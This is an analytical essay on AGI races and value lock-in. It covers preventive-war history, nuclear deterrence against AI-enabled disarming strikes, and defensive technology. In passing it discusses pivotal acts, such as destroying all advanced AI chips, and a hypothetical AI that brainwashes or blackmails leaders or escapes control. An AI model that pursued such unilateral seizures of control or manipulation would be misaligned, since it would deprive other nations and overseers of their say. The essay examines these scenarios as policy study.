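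The prospect of lock-in makes racing alone more attractive, because the choice in these models depends on how much worse catastrophe is than defeat. If A thinks that B's permanent rule would be as bad as extinction, C is 0 and A races. Suppose that ruin is worth 0 to A and a world run on A's own values is worth 1, as in the last section. C then reaches 1.6 only if B's world is worth about 0.61 to A, and 8.9 only if it is worth about 0.90. So in this model, fear of catastrophe restrains only rivals who could live fairly contentedly under each other's rule. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, open letters and safety summits as signs that people take the danger more seriously than before, but these don't show how leaders compare it with defeat.

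Even rivals who would both rather stop need to know whether the other has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop, and going further risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Both stop by a definite point if each sees immediately when the other stops, but they may continue until disaster occurs if that information arrives too slowly.

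Faster news of a stop doesn't always help, though. In one of their examples, each firm gives the other only about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. Both can still stop together if the news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is shorter, each does better by racing on until it sees that the other has stopped, so the joint stop fails. Stopping first and relying on the other to follow becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.6.

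### How locking in differs from racing

Once nobody can overtake an actor, p is 0 and it can reflect for as long as it likes before locking in its values. Early entrenchment is therefore most tempting to an actor whose lead may not last. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that a short period of secure rule can lead to a longer one, so such an actor could instead use its lead to entrench its power and leave its values open. That might be wiser for A, but B would still lose its say in the future.

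An AI catastrophe would hurt both rivals, so it doesn't deter Tan's players. But if A locks in its values too soon, A itself loses the better values it might have reached. In Tan's model, a loss that falls only on the leader does make it wait for a larger prize. So A has a reason to hold back that a racer doesn't, provided A expects to learn something.

In other ways, lock-in is more dangerous than a race. Racers can slow down after a scare, and the RAND report assumes that even the loser gets something from AGI. An actor that has locked in its values can't correct a mistake, and the loser may get nothing. B may also get less warning of a lock-in than of a race.

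### When the plan itself is a threat

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe want the first safe AGI project to perform a *pivotal act*, a unilateral step that stops everyone else from building AGI. One common example is destroying all the world's advanced AI chips. Even if the aim is only to prevent extinction, other projects would still lose control of their future.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that merely planning such an act does harm. A company with this plan has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and outsiders then find it hard to work with them. Staff leave and talk, so other developers learn that the company is willing to destroy their property, and perhaps to endanger them. Those developers then become more desperate and take more risks to get ahead. This can happen years before the company has an AGI, and even if it never carries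 out the plan.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a later post by Critch, suggests that many people and institutions could make the world safe through many smaller steps. One of its examples is a more secure internet with a network of devices that would shut down equipment running rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of pivotal acts, replied by asking who would control these devices and what would happen to countries that refused monitoring of their computers. He thought the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Another commenter objected to making pivotal acts taboo, since people would then be badly prepared if one turned out to be necessary.

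Yudkowsky is right that spreading the work among many institutions doesn't remove the need for force. But even if a pivotal act is necessary, Critch's point about fear still holds, because rivals respond to what they expect to happen, whatever the reasons for it. If B learns that A plans to entrench first, B will think A more likely to move first and may decide that waiting is too risky.

Governments can cause the same alarm by talking openly about victory. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. China and Russia would have good reason to see this as a threat. Disowning such plans afterwards would probably do little to reassure them.

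### Does entrenching at home calm a rival?

A might lock in its values only within its own borders. This could reassure B if those values included leaving other countries alone, since B would no longer have to fear what A's next government might want. A would also have less reason to fear B's influence on its citizens, and so less reason to attack B to stop it.

But B may not believe that A will stop at its own borders, because A would need much the same systems in either case. A's success would also prove that lock-in works, which B may have doubted. And B would lose hope that A's people might one day share B's values.

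That last loss can matter even if B's suspicions stay the same. Suppose A and B each hold half of the world, and the whole is worth 100 to B. B's own half is worth 50, and a 20% chance that A's half will eventually come to share B's values adds 10. A war now would destroy 20% of everything and give B an even chance of taking the rest, so it is worth 40. If B thinks there is a 30% chance that A will later conquer it, leaving it nothing, peace is worth 70% of 60, or 42, and B does not attack. If A is about to lock in its values at home, B can no longer count on the extra 10, so peace is worth only 70% of 50, or 35, and B attacks.

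To prevent this, the entrenchment itself would have to reduce B's fear of conquest from 30% to below 20%. A law that bound A's future governments to stay within their borders might do that, if B could check that it was real. A secret programme to make A's army and police permanently loyal would probably increase B's fear.

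## How often have states attacked to stop a rival's rise?

In the models so far, A attacks whenever it expects to do better by fighting than by waiting. Real governments have often been in a similar position, with a rival gaining on them or building a weapon that could ruin them. Some attacked, but many held back, partly for reasons the models leave out.

### Counting the wars

Pre-emptive wars are very rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states since 1816 and counted only three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. So the reciprocal fear that Schelling described has seldom started a war. One reason, in Reiter's view, is that a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of its friends. In October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda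 Meir, learned that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours. She decided not to strike first because Israel would need American help.

Preventive wars seem more common than pre-emptive ones, though they are harder to count. Lindley's *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006) covers the 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997 with more than a thousand battle casualties. His best estimate was that 29% of them, about 23 wars, were pre-emptive or preventive. Other classifications gave figures from 19% to 33%. If Reiter is right that so few wars were pre-emptive, most of Lindley's 23 must have been preventive.

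That estimate depends on a rough method. Lindley used databases that record which states in a dispute wanted to change the status quo and which wanted to keep it. He assumed that a state content with the status quo would attack a dissatisfied one only out of fear. The method can miss declining powers that also wanted conquests, as Japan did in 1941, and can include states that fought for another reason, such as helping an ally.

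One of Lindley's results fits the theory well. States that attacked out of fear had less than half the power of their targets, while dissatisfied attackers had at least twice the power of theirs. The fearful attackers may have reasoned like A in the earlier example, which was willing to fight at very poor odds if the alternative was losing everything.

Jack Levy, another political scientist, argued in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that prevention is better understood as a motive for war than as a type of war. A war usually has several causes, and fear of decline may explain much or little of it. Leaders' statements are poor evidence of their motives, because a government that wants territory has good reason to say it acted from fear. Private records from before the war are more useful. In 1914, German generals privately worried that Russia would complete its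 rearmament within about three years, but historians still disagree about how much that worry contributed to the war.

Counting wars also leaves out the times when a state feared a rival's rise and did not attack. Graham Allison tried to include these in *Destined for War* (2017). He found 16 cases in 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Critics dispute his choice of cases, and the declining power didn't start all of the wars. All 12 began before 1945, so they provide little evidence about rivals with nuclear weapons.

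### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are a closer comparison for AI than rising powers in general, because a rival can sometimes see a programme coming, may have only a few years to act, and can target specific buildings. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it.

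Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks on nuclear programmes were more likely if the two countries had fought before, if the country building the programme was highly autocratic, and if the two had opposed interests in foreign policy. Another team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code, and got the same estimate for the effect of past fighting. This supports the original calculations, but it doesn't show that past fighting caused the attacks.

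Fuhrmann and Kreps found no support for the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters such attacks. Governments accepted serious consequences if they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or become aggressive in other ways.

However, the targets in this study didn't have nuclear weapons, so the attackers risked only limited retaliation. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would be much more dangerous. The count also includes strikes made during ongoing wars, as Fuhrmann and Kreps explained on the political science site Good Authority.

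Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941 in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. In 1943, the Allies attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for the German programme. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and American aircraft hit Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. The attackers in these cases were already at war, so they had little more to lose by hitting a nuclear site. Few governments have taken the much bigger step of starting a war over a nuclear programme.

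### Two attacks the United States decided against

The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test in August 1949. Some Americans wanted to use this advantage to stop other countries from getting the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued in 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that such ideas were surprisingly widespread among officials and military officers until about 1954.

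An American atomic attack in the late 1940s would probably not have defeated the Soviet Union. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946. In 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities and concluded that it would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry without forcing a surrender. NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper for President Truman, considered preventive war. It predicted that the Soviet Union could still overrun most of Europe and Asia after an atomic attack, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

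Truman's government disciplined people who publicly argued for war. In September 1950, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week. The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) that a moral norm against starting wars explains much of American restraint. The norm's influence is hard to separate from that of the military doubts, because officials had both reasons at once. Eisenhower had raised the possibility of starting a war in the 1953 letter that Powell quotes, but in 1954 he told reporters that preventive war was "an impossibility today".

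By the 1960s, American forces were much stronger, and the next potential target, China, was much weaker. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the planning against China's first nuclear bomb in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). Officials considered air strikes, sabotage and a raid by Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan. In July 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help or at least tolerate American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

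Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, concluded in 1964 that a Chinese bomb wouldn't alter the real balance of power in Asia, and so didn't justify a strike that would do serious political damage and carry high military risks. In September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test than attack it without provocation. China tested its bomb a month later.

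Kennedy and Johnson faced the same Chinese nuclear programme and had roughly the same military options, but Kennedy considered force more seriously. In *Nuclear Beliefs* (2017), Rachel Whitlark attributes much of the difference to their personal beliefs, arguing that Kennedy was more worried about what a nuclear China would do. If she is right, a forecast about AI has to consider who will be in office as well as how fast the technology improves.

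### Attacks that went ahead

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. Prime Minister Menachem Begin compared the danger of an Iraqi nuclear weapon to the Holocaust. The reactor was a single exposed target, and Iraq could not easily retaliate because it was already fighting Iran.

The raid succeeded in closing off one route to a bomb, but its longer-term effects are disputed. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, later thanked the pilots for making that war easier. But an analysis published by the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, found that the raid led Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons with far more focus and determination. By that account, Iraq was on the verge of being able to make a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted its work.

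The invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows that a government can fight a preventive war over a programme that doesn't exist. The year before, President George W. Bush's administration had made pre-emption its official doctrine, using the word much more broadly than the American military, whose definition required incontrovertible evidence of an imminent attack. After the invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

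The terrorist attacks of September 2001 had also made American leaders act on much lower probabilities. According to the journalist Ron Suskind in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney, by then vice-president, said that the government should respond to a 1% chance of terrorists getting nuclear help as if it were a certainty. Cheney's threshold was lower than the chance of lock-in at which A fought in the earlier example, about 8%, even though A's threshold may have seemed implausibly low for a government.

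In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leadership. The United States joined nine days later and bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called Iran's programme a threat to Israel's survival, although American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building a bomb. An early American assessment found that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay was closer to two years. Inspectors also lost track of much of Iran's enriched uranium. The strikes did not settle the matter, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, though they may have had other aims as well.

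### Did anyone expect to lose forever?

None of these governments expected a rival to lock in its values for the whole world. Americans who wanted to attack the Soviet Union mostly feared that it would soon be able to devastate American cities. In 1964, American officials worried that China would become bolder towards its neighbours. Both would have been serious setbacks, but the United States could expect to remain powerful and have more chances later.

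The United States benefited from waiting. President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after China's first nuclear test, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without a war between the superpowers. A government that waits can benefit if its rival's leaders, policies or political system change. A successful lock-in would remove that possibility, so American restraint in 1949 or 1964 is weak evidence that a government would tolerate a rival's lock-in.

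Israel's leaders have come closer to fearing a permanent loss, because a few bombs could destroy a country that small. They bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and nuclear sites in Iran in 2025. The Allies, who attacked Germany's nuclear program during the Second World War, had a similar fear that a German bomb might give Hitler victory. So the most extreme fears tended to lead to attacks. But these attackers also had less to lose than the United States would have had in a war with the Soviet Union, either because the target was weaker or because they were already at war. There are too few cases to tell how much the fear of a permanent loss contributed to the decisions to attack.

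### What would make an attack over AGI likely

Burdette and Demelash based their study on four variables: how power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes both war and extreme demands the rival might make once it is stronger. The table applies the four variables to two of the historical cases and to a race for AGI between the United States and China.

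| | United States and China, 1964 | Israel and Iraq, 1981 | A race for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shift in power** | Small, according to the State Department's study | Possibly fatal for Israel | Unknown, but some expect a decisive one |
| **Would an attack work?** | It might only delay the bomb | It could destroy one exposed reactor | It depends on how widely the computing is spread |
| **Cost of attacking** | Political isolation and a possible war with China | Limited, because Iraq was fighting Iran | Possible nuclear war |
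| **Is conflict inevitable?** | Officials doubted it | Israeli leaders thought so | It depends on the leaders |

The first variable includes how fast power would shift and how long the change would last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 430* (2025) that if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind will think it has time to catch up. It may not think so if AI systems improve themselves and change the military balance very quickly. Burdette and Demelash considered an attack most likely if leaders expected explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and a lasting benefit from being first.

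These beliefs about the future can influence decisions before anyone knows whether they are true. Clark sees a dilemma in telling leaders how powerful AI could become, because it might help them prepare but might also make them more willing to attack. He expects most people to say that leaders should be informed anyway, but he doesn't think that answer is conclusive. Warnings about lock-in could also increase the danger if they convince governments that a rival's victory would be permanent and offer no way to prevent it other than attacking.

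Even a frightened government has to believe that it can stop the rival by force, and that doing so won't start a general war as bad as defeat. Leaders would need to hold all these beliefs at once, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash judged war unlikely in absolute terms.

One proposal is to make attacks harder by spreading AI development across many protected data centres with spare capacity. This should help once the data centres are finished. During construction, though, the rival can see that an attack will soon be much less effective, which gives it a reason to attack sooner. The builder would therefore be safest if it spread out its data centres early, before anyone thought AGI was close.

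### Why a monopolist might attack

Burdette and Demelash also concluded that a state with a monopoly on AGI would be more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent such a monopoly. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks in general, including those that stop short of war.

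The stronger side is the more dangerous one, partly because a state that already has AGI knows much more about what it can do, while a state that only fears a rival's AGI has to guess. The monopolist could also use its AGI to plan an attack and defend itself against retaliation. It might have only a short time to act before its rival caught up.

The earlier example shows how much such a lead could be worth. Suppose B has AGI and would win a war today 90% of the time, but A will catch up next period and make the odds even. If war destroys 20% of everything, fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 20 = 14.4 to B. Even if A later keeps only what it could win by force, the best peace it can offer B is worth 12.4, so B attacks. If war would destroy more than about 27%, A could offer enough to prevent it. A nuclear-armed A could probably inflict more damage than that on B.

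The United States let its atomic monopoly end without attacking the Soviet Union, although some of its officers wanted to. This is the closest precedent, and it suggests that a state with a monopoly on AGI might also hold back. But the United States had few bombs at first, and its planners doubted that the bombs could win a war. A state whose AGI could disarm its rival would not have that reason for restraint, though it might still have moral reasons.

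Another RAND paper, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence"), also draws on past shifts in power and on nuclear proliferation, and warns that the pressure to attack could be strong both before and after AGI arrives. Uncertainty about AGI could increase that pressure, because leaders would have to consider very bad outcomes. It could also make them more cautious, since few leaders want to take a huge risk over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Uncertainty made American officials more cautious in 1964, but it pushed the Bush administration toward attack in 2003.

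### The United States and China

The two countries most likely to face this decision both have nuclear weapons. In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over something as apparently harmless as training an AI system. They also doubt that an attack would eliminate a rival's programme, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks could. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. That could leave them unprepared for an AI system that escapes control, but it would also give them less reason to attack.

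The same paper gives several reasons not to rely on this restraint. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles that would have worsened its position but not ended its independence. A government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. A race could therefore turn an ordinary crisis over the island into a war, even if no one planned to attack a data centre.

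Of the reasons for doubt, the leaders' disbelief seems the least likely to last. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is science fiction. The slogan doesn't show that he plans to go to war over AI, however, and they also point out that his government has allowed sales of advanced chips to China, which a country determined to win a race would be unlikely to do. They don't think China is clearly racing towards superintelligence either, but they worry that it could start if Americans keep insisting that there is a race.

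Some analysts already want the American government to consider using force or other means to stop China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to prevent China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Theft would be much less dangerous than bombing, but it works only if the leader can't use its advantage before others catch up. The report casts doubt on the idea that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and says its arrival may be neither sudden nor easy to observe. In that case, a government might not know whether it was too early or too late to intervene.

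Such an exercise could help officials discover problems before a crisis. But if it leaked, it could alarm China for the same reasons that plans for a pivotal act alarm other developers. The two governments at least have a way to discuss such fears. Their leaders talked about AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

Mistaken intelligence could bring the US and China into conflict much sooner than a race to AGI could. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026), an article for The Intercept, retells a CNN report about an incident that spring. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship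 by force.

This was a false alarm of the kind that Schelling worried about, although nobody thought China was about to attack. A language model had helped to produce the suspicion about the cargo, and that suspicion was enough to start preparations for using force against a nuclear power. A false report that China was close to AGI could be harder to correct, because sailors can search a ship for nuclear parts but cannot enter a data centre in China to find out what it is training.

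## Do secure retaliation and strong defences remove the reason to strike?

In the example of preventive war, A was willing to fight at terrible odds because B's lock-in would leave A no chance in any later war. But A would still have strong bargaining power if it could destroy B's cities even after B had won the race to AGI. Strategists call this ability a *secure second strike*, meaning that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return.

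Fearon, whose bargaining model the example follows, thinks states will still be able to retaliate after AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. If he is right, B can't impose its values on a nuclear-armed A by force, and A's later chance in the example should be above zero.

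### Why a disarming strike is hard to trust

To escape retaliation, B would have to destroy A's weapons before A could use them or intercept them in flight. Destroying them first would mean finding A's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and hitting them all at nearly the same moment. Fearon doubts that any AI system could reliably estimate the chance of success, because the plan would have thousands of uncertain steps and B could never test it on the real targets. Even if each of 1,000 independent steps worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only 37% of the time. B could survive some failures, but Sam Winter-Levy, a national security researcher, pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

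A could also make its weapons harder to target at little cost. It could build decoys, or move its launchers at random by tossing coins, since no intelligence can predict the tosses without seeing the result. Fearon mentions a suggestion that countries keep missile submarines in large lakes such as Baikal or Superior, where foreign submarine hunters can't follow.

A cyberattack on A's command network would probably disable it only temporarily, so B would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A could prepare by disconnecting the network from the internet and sending orders with printed tables of random codes. Some countries have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country.

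Fearon thinks near-perfect defence is harder still. A could overwhelm B's interceptors with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo aimed at a port, or a small bomb smuggled in with illegal drugs.

A huge economy would not solve B's problem either. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon writes that the stronger side usually won conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons, but that conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, as it probably would if its survival were at stake.

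### What retaliation does to the example

B's nuclear weapons make war much more destructive for A, and A's own give it something to bargain with later. Suppose a war would destroy 80% of everything and leave each side an even chance of getting the rest. War now would be worth 2 to A. If A's deterrent lasts, A can count on at least that much next period, so peace is worth up to 2.9. If B finds a way around the deterrent and leaves A with nothing next period, peace is worth only 1.

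| Share of everything that war destroys | A attacks if the chance that its deterrent will fail is above |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 47% |
| 90% | A never attacks |

So A doesn't need to be sure that its deterrent will last. With a war this destructive, even a one-in-three chance of permanent defeat isn't enough to make A attack. This assumes, as before, that the war's damage is permanent and that A doesn't consider B's world worse than nothing.

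### How B might still gain a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of mere months could give one side a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear deterrents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose a race in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) but share some of this concern. They warn that AI could help locate hidden missiles and submarines, and that swarms of autonomous weapons could knock out command centres very quickly.

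The most detailed argument doesn't assume superintelligence. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented disarming strikes. Suppose A can build another missile for $1 million, but B needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. B must then spend ten times as much as A to counter each new missile. Much of the price of such hardware pays for design, testing and paperwork. If AI did that work for B but not for A, the interceptor might cost $100,000, and A would run out of money first.

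A longer version of the argument, Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, sets out three things that B would have to achieve at once:

- **Delay A's response.** Missiles from submarines near A's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while A's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order retaliation. Cyberattacks could add to the confusion.
- **Find nearly all of A's hidden forces.** Radar satellites might detect the wakes of moving submarines, and underwater drones could then follow them.
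- **Intercept whatever survives.** This might take about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The United States now has 44 on the ground, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target.

Pimpale thinks B's best chance would come in peacetime, when most missiles and bombers are at known bases and only a few submarines are at sea. With a large enough lead in AI, B might be ready in two to five years.

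Each of these tasks is difficult. Seawater blocks most radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide because neither detects the other. A could play recordings of submarines into the ocean to create false targets, or hang netting over roads to hide its launchers. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online post, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean missile, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment.

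The result therefore depends on whether B could build these systems faster than A could respond. New weapons take a long time to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. But A could deploy decoys and netting much faster, and it would see B launching thousands of satellites.

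A would be less likely to notice if B got better at analysing the data its satellites and spies already collect. Winter-Levy thinks there could then be a period when B could find A's forces without A knowing it. Something like this may have happened in the Cold War, when the American navy tracked Soviet submarines better than many people realised, though never well enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

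B could also try to influence the people who would order the retaliation. Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI can brainwash or blackmail leaders at will, but he considers this fanciful. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* discusses a milder version, in which B makes a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war, while using propaganda to persuade A's elite that resistance is hopeless. For this to work, B would have to know exactly how far it could push. A's leaders could also ask their own AI systems to check B's arguments, if those systems are good and A can trust them.

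Fearon sets superintelligence aside because nobody can say what it would be like. Rendall and colleagues object that he does so too quickly, since a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They are right that his examples can't rule out every invention, but his argument about testing doesn't depend on knowing what B will invent. B's leaders would still have to risk their cities on a system that nobody had ever used in a real war.

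### How sure would B have to be?

Tan's model of the AGI race assumes that the loser has no second strike. For comparison, Tan also gives a simple rule for a nuclear standoff. If a first strike has a chance π of disarming the other side, it pays only when

πV − (1 − π)D > I,

where V is the value of winning, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. Suppose that retaliation would do 1,000 of damage and the attack itself would cost 10. If winning is worth 100, B needs to be about 92% sure of success. If winning is worth 1,000, because B could then fix its values for the whole world, 51% is enough. Retaliation that would easily deter an ordinary conquest may therefore not deter a bid for permanent control.

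B's view of partial success also matters. Many academic strategists think that destroying 90% of a rival's weapons achieves little, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who values limiting the damage and expects a permanent reward could accept a strike that those strategists would call a failure.

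### What leaders believe about their weapons

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist with a chapter in the same collection as Fearon's, argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. Even if B could never disarm A, A might attack because it thought B would soon be able to, or B might attack because it wrongly thought it already could. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military power. He admits this will be difficult because AI companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate that power to investors.

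Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's rule shows how much this fear depends on beliefs. If both sides trust their second strikes, attacking alone is no better than a mutual attack, because the other side will retaliate anyway, and being hit first is only slightly worse. With a loss l of 0.1 and a gain g of 0, waiting is best unless the chance that the other side will attack is above 91%. If leaders come to believe that the first strike will decide everything, as in the −100 game, this threshold falls to about 2%, even if the weapons are the same.

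A government that fears it could not retaliate after a first strike may prepare to launch on the first warning of an attack, or let junior commanders fire without orders from the capital. Both measures make retaliation more certain, but they also make an accidental war more likely. The United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals to close gaps they see in their deterrents, as Kimball (2026) notes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

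Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, suggests that a faster race to AGI might be safer, because the greatest danger comes from the long period when nobody knows what rivals can do. She could be right if AGI turned out not to weaken nuclear deterrence. If AGI did weaken it, a faster race would give A less time to protect its forces.

### When defence reassures and when it threatens

Secure submarines protect A by threatening B's cities, while strong defences protect it by making attacks fail. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called for "d/acc", meaning defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He wants inventors to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over others, such as secure software and clean indoor air that stops the spread of disease. He gives the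 example of Switzerland, whose mountains have helped it stay free.

Such technologies could let A live with a B that locked in its values at home, as MacAskill's lasting defence-dominance could. In the earlier example of entrenchment at home, B held half the world and had an even chance of winning the rest in a war. It kept the peace only if it saw less than a 20% chance that A would later conquer it. If better defences cut an attacker's chance of winning from a half to a quarter, war would be worth only 20 to B instead of 40, and B would keep the peace even if it saw a 60% chance of later conquest. The defences should also make that conquest less likely. The same would hold for A if B were entrenching.

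However, this only works if the defences last and A cares mainly about its own territory. MacAskill notes in an essay for Forethought that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. And if A believes that B will treat its own people terribly, strong defences make it harder for anyone to intervene without making B's rule any more tolerable to A.

Some defences also make an attack easier. Suppose A has 300 missiles and B builds a shield that can stop 14 of them. If A attacked first, 286 would get through, so the shield would be nearly useless. But if B attacked first and destroyed 95% of A's missiles, only 15 would remain, and the shield would stop all but one. A would have good reason to see such a shield as preparation for a first strike, even if B's leaders built it to protect their people. Russia's development of a nuclear-powered torpedo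 seems to have been partly a response to American missile defence.

Jervis's question, whether outsiders can tell defence from offence, therefore has to be asked about each technology separately. Air filters and repairs to hospital software do little to help B attack A. Mueller thinks the same is true of most measures that protect AI data centres, though they can be expensive. A national missile shield is much harder to interpret. Even air filters could alarm A if B installed them everywhere while working on new viruses, but B could reduce that fear by sharing the filter designs with A.

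### Do more than two actors help?

B can't win just by disarming A, because there are other powers in the world. If A has nuclear-armed allies, B may have to disarm them all at once. For example, the NATO treaty would commit Britain and France to respond to an attack on the United States, although Pimpale finds it very unclear whether they would.

States can also form a coalition before anyone attacks. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposes in the RAND collection that a group of states agree on AI safety standards and punish violations in steps, from cutting off advanced chips to trade embargoes and, in extreme cases, force. He thinks such enforcement would differ from a sudden attack by a frightened rival because the rules would be known in advance. A coalition that controlled most of the chip supply could slow B down without using force.

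Each member would prefer to leave the burden to the others, though. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called a simple version of this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Suppose that stopping B is worth 10 to each state, that any one state can do it alone by giving up 4, and that they decide separately. If each acts just often enough that the others do equally well by acting or waiting, the chance that nobody acts is 16% with two states and 32% with five. If lock-in would be so bad that stopping B is worth 40 to each, the chance with five states falls to 6%. The prospect of permanent defeat should therefore make states less willing to rely on others to act, provided they all see the danger in time.

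Strong defences can instead strengthen the reason to strike. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), the political scientists Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued that European powers were slow to unite against Hitler partly because they expected defenders to have the advantage, so each thought it could let others do the early fighting. Before 1914, they had expected attackers to have the advantage and stood so closely by their allies that a local crisis pulled them all into war. So if B's neighbours feel safe behind their own defences, they may not join A until it is too late.

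The risk that someone moves first also grows with the number of actors. If each has an independent 5% chance of attempting lock-in, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two actors and 37% with nine, the current number of nuclear-armed states. Most of the nine are far behind in AI, so the 37% figure overstates the danger today, but theft or cheaper technology could bring some of them closer.

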